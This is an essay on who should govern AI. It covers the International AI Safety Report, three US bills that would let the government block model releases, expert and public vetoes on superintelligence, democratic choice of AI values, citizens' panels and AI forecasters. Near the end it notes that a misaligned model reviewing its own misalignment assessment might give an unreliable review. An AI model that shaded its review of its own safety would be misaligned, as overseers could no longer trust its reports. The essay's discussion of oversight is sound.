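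The International AI Safety Report began with a meeting of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and several international bodies nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the content. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways of managing them, but does not recommend particular policies.

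Both bodies therefore advise, and come close to what Pielke calls honest brokers. The rule against recommendations suits them well, because voters haven't authorised either body to say how much risk a country should accept. Their work still involves some value judgements, such as how much space to give to job losses and how much to extinction. The governments that excluded military AI from the UN panel's work also left out some of the most dangerous uses.

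The rule would do harm if it made the experts too timid to compare options. They can say how much each policy would probably reduce a risk without recommending one. When nobody can yet answer a question, the most useful thing they could tell governments is which studies might help and how long those would take.

### Three bills before Congress

Congress is considering who should have the power to stop an AI release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

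| Bill | Who would evaluate models | How the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

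Government evaluators don't need to please the companies they inspect, but the government may struggle to hire people who could earn far more at those companies. Independent organisations may find it easier to recruit. However, if companies can choose which organisation evaluates them, the organisations may compete by being lenient.

The default when nobody decides also matters. Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased until someone approves it. Officials who expect blame for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine would have a reason to hold back approval. If a regulator instead has to act to stop a release, it may not find convincing evidence in time.

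SAFE goes furthest, letting a government centre for AI standards require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

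All three bills would leave a large value judgement to appointed officials. "Unacceptably dangerous" is much vaguer than a 2% inflation target, and public opinion about AI is probably less settled than opinion about prices, so the bills only partly meet Tucker's conditions for delegation. The president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary at will, which gives voters some control over the judgement. Congress could give them more by setting a limit on the total risk from all releases in a year and letting the regulator divide it among models. Nobody can measure that risk precisely, but members of Congress would at least have to defend the limit they chose.

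### Scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement that would give both experts and the public a veto over developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The statement calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI.

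Rudner argued that scientists can't declare something safe without judging how serious a mistake would be. By that argument, leaving the facts about AI to experts and the values to the public, rather than to representatives, would still leave experts making value judgements. Who should decide may also depend on which scientists count as experts on AI.

If scientists and the public each have a veto, each can catch the other's mistakes. Suppose scientists would wrongly approve a dangerous project 10% of the time and the public would do so 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both would approve it only 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). But two vetoes also block more safe projects. If scientists would approve a safe project 80% of the time and the public 60%, both would approve it only 48% of the time. People who think a mistake could end human history will accept that tradeoff, but someone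 with a disease that superintelligence might cure may not.

The two vetoes protect much less if the public simply believes the scientists. Everyone would then approve any dangerous project that the scientists approved, which is 10% of dangerous projects in this example.

The statement does not name anyone to decide whether its conditions have been met. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with it, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe, or should never be developed. The result is evidence of caution but, like the polls on expert rule, it is far from consent. A vote in a legislature after public hearings would come closer, although one country's legislature could consent only for its own people.

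### Who should choose an AI system's values

People can agree that an AI model is safe to release and still disagree about how it should respond to some requests. An assistant may help someone write an argument against abortion or refuse, and its developers influence which it does. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of making a system follow certain values from the normative problem of choosing those values. They ask whether experts in ethics or the people affected should choose.

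Common training methods don't settle who should decide how an AI model behaves. In one method, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In another, developers write a list of principles, often called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. Philosophers or the public could supply the ratings or the principles.

Supporters of public choice argue that it would produce better values, because people know what is good for them and experts have biases. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters still need to show that experts' biases are worse than the public's, and that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Condorcet's theorem does little to help the case for public choice, because it could also apply to a large panel of ethicists. It also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, while supporters of public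 choice often begin by doubting that anyone knows whether such answers exist.

A different argument says that experts would wrong people by imposing values on them, even if the values were good. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version concerns coercion, and that it needs four premises:

1. A company can coerce people through the values it gives an AI system.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
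3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts have no other way to avoid or justify it.

Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. If you can easily use another assistant or walk to a butcher, the developers haven't coerced you, just as a vegan shop doesn't coerce you by not selling meat. But if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the developers have restricted your freedom. The first premise therefore depends on how much choice people have, and a government could protect them by preventing monopolies and keeping differently aligned systems available.

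This answer works for people who choose the system, but not for everyone it affects. If a landlord uses an AI system to reject applicants, a prospective tenant can't switch to a different one. Competition may even make her position worse, because landlords can choose the system that suits them. The argument for giving the public a say seems stronger for systems that make decisions about people than for personal assistants.

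The second premise is open to question because it requires confidence that coercion is usually wrong, while public choice is attractive partly because people are so uncertain about morality. The two may be consistent, since people can be surer of some moral claims than of others.

The third premise has two problems. Any democratic procedure assumes some values, for example that each vote should count equally, and people who reject those values may not accept the result. A procedure that keeps only what everybody can agree on may also produce principles too vague to guide a model, such as "Be fair", which would not settle whether it should help with the abortion essay.

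Against the fourth premise, experts could use a rule designed for moral uncertainty. They give each moral view a probability of being right, score how good or bad an action would be on each view, and choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that buying meat is fine, which they score as 1, and a 20% chance that it is a serious wrong, which they score as −10. The expected score is

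0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

If refusing scores 0, the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think meat is probably fine. If the chance of serious wrong is 5%, buying the meat scores 0.45, so the assistant should buy it. The rule makes the reasoning explicit, but someone still has to choose the probabilities and put the different moral views on one scale. A customer who disagrees with those numbers has little reason to accept the result just because a formula produced it.

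Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach is likely to be enough alone. In one combination they describe, the public is asked which reasons matter and experts add any that people have missed. That seems a sensible use of experts, who are better placed to notice a missing reason than to say how much it should count.

Companies have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. About half of their ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The company decided which of the public's ideas to use. It trained an experimental model on the public's version, and later added a principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its actual products.

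### Citizens chosen by lot

A panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot could offer something that specialists and elected politicians do not. Organisers usually balance the group by characteristics such as age, sex and region. Its members typically meet for several days, question experts who disagree with one another, and write recommendations, which are nearly always non-binding.

Mark Brown's five elements of representation show what such a panel can supply:

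- *Authorisation.* Nobody votes for the members. A lottery gives them standing to speak from experience, but not to act for anyone else.
- *Accountability.* Members have to justify their views to one another, but the public can't punish them for a bad recommendation.
- *Expertise.* They learn from specialists and can tell the public where those specialists agree and where they have conflicts of interest.
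- *Participation.* Everyone may have the same chance of being chosen, but people who are not chosen can't join however much they care.
- *Resemblance.* Members bring experiences that experts and politicians may lack.

A panel can resemble the country without being an exact miniature of it. Brown thinks members should bring perspectives, not defend the interests of groups they supposedly stand for. If 2% of people use a wheelchair, a randomly chosen panel of 25 would probably include no wheelchair users, so it may be better to ensure that it includes one.

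The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that people who work on AI rely too much on such panels. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell rests part of the objection on Pitkin's point that resembling a group is not the same as acting for it. He adds that a panel disbands before anyone can hold it to account.

Farrell suggests that engineers like these panels because choosing a small sample to stand for something larger is a familiar technical problem. Companies may like them because they can consult the public while keeping control of the most important decisions. In 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for "democratic" ways to decide questions such as how its systems should describe public figures. The results would not bind the company, and its examples did not include who decides when to release a model or who gets the money.

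Farrell and Han would focus more on lasting groups with something at stake, such as unions, parties and patients' organisations. They give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, and an early proposal favoured patients who would gain the most years of life, usually younger ones. Patients and donors' families argued with them, and after a decade the groups reached a compromise that most of those involved could accept, partly because the same people had to keep dealing with one another.

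Defenders of citizens' panels can accept that a panel isn't a small parliament. Brown judges a panel by what it adds to a wider system in which elected bodies supply the authority. He also describes panels that persuaded lawmakers to promise either to adopt their recommendations or to explain publicly why not. Lasting groups tend to leave out people who are badly organised, whereas a panel chosen by lottery can include someone whom no union or company would have sent.

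Two national panels suggest that a government's promise about how it will treat a panel's proposals matters a great deal. In 2017 an Irish panel of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate panel "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The panel's members could complain, but no rule required him to keep the promise.

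A citizens' panel on AI would be most useful for advising on how much risk to accept and for what benefits. Congress could consult one before setting a limit for the regulator, and require the responsible committee to respond publicly to the panel's recommendations. That would meet part of Farrell and Han's objection, because elected members would make the decision and answer for it. The public has no such control when a company convenes a panel and chooses which advice to follow.

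### When AI systems supply the expertise

AI systems are themselves becoming expert advisers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. A legislator can therefore use AI to get a forecast of next quarter's inflation within minutes, and it will probably be about as good as a professional's. However, these questions were all answered within months, so the results are much weaker evidence of how well AI can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

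By making expertise easier to get, AI could weaken one of the main reasons for deferring to agencies, which is that they employ most of the people who understand the subject. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so a member who doubted the arsenic figures in 2001 would have needed a toxicologist and several weeks to check them. An AI system could now recalculate the benefits for a different dose curve during a hearing. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to interpret unclear laws themselves, and a judge who knows no biochemistry could at least use AI to find out what biochemists mean by "protein".

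Legislators who all consult the same AI model do not get independent opinions, and a single error can mislead them all. Using models from different developers and asking each for the strongest evidence against its answer would be safer, although models trained on similar material may share the same errors. Human specialists would still need to check important results.

The adviser may also be connected to the model being judged. Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may find errors in the assessment, but a fault that made the model dangerous might also make its review unreliable. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release should not depend on advice from the model in question or from its maker's other models.

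Better forecasts do not settle the trade-offs either. An AI system might better estimate how many deaths each arsenic limit would prevent, and could show who would pay, but how far to tighten the limit would still depend on the value placed on a life. If the system recommends a particular limit, its recommendation depends on such a value, which may come from its training data or from principles its developers chose. A member of Congress can ask what that value is and how the recommendation would change with a different one. A member who votes for the limit only because the system recommended it has explained the decision no better than the British ministers who said they were following the science.
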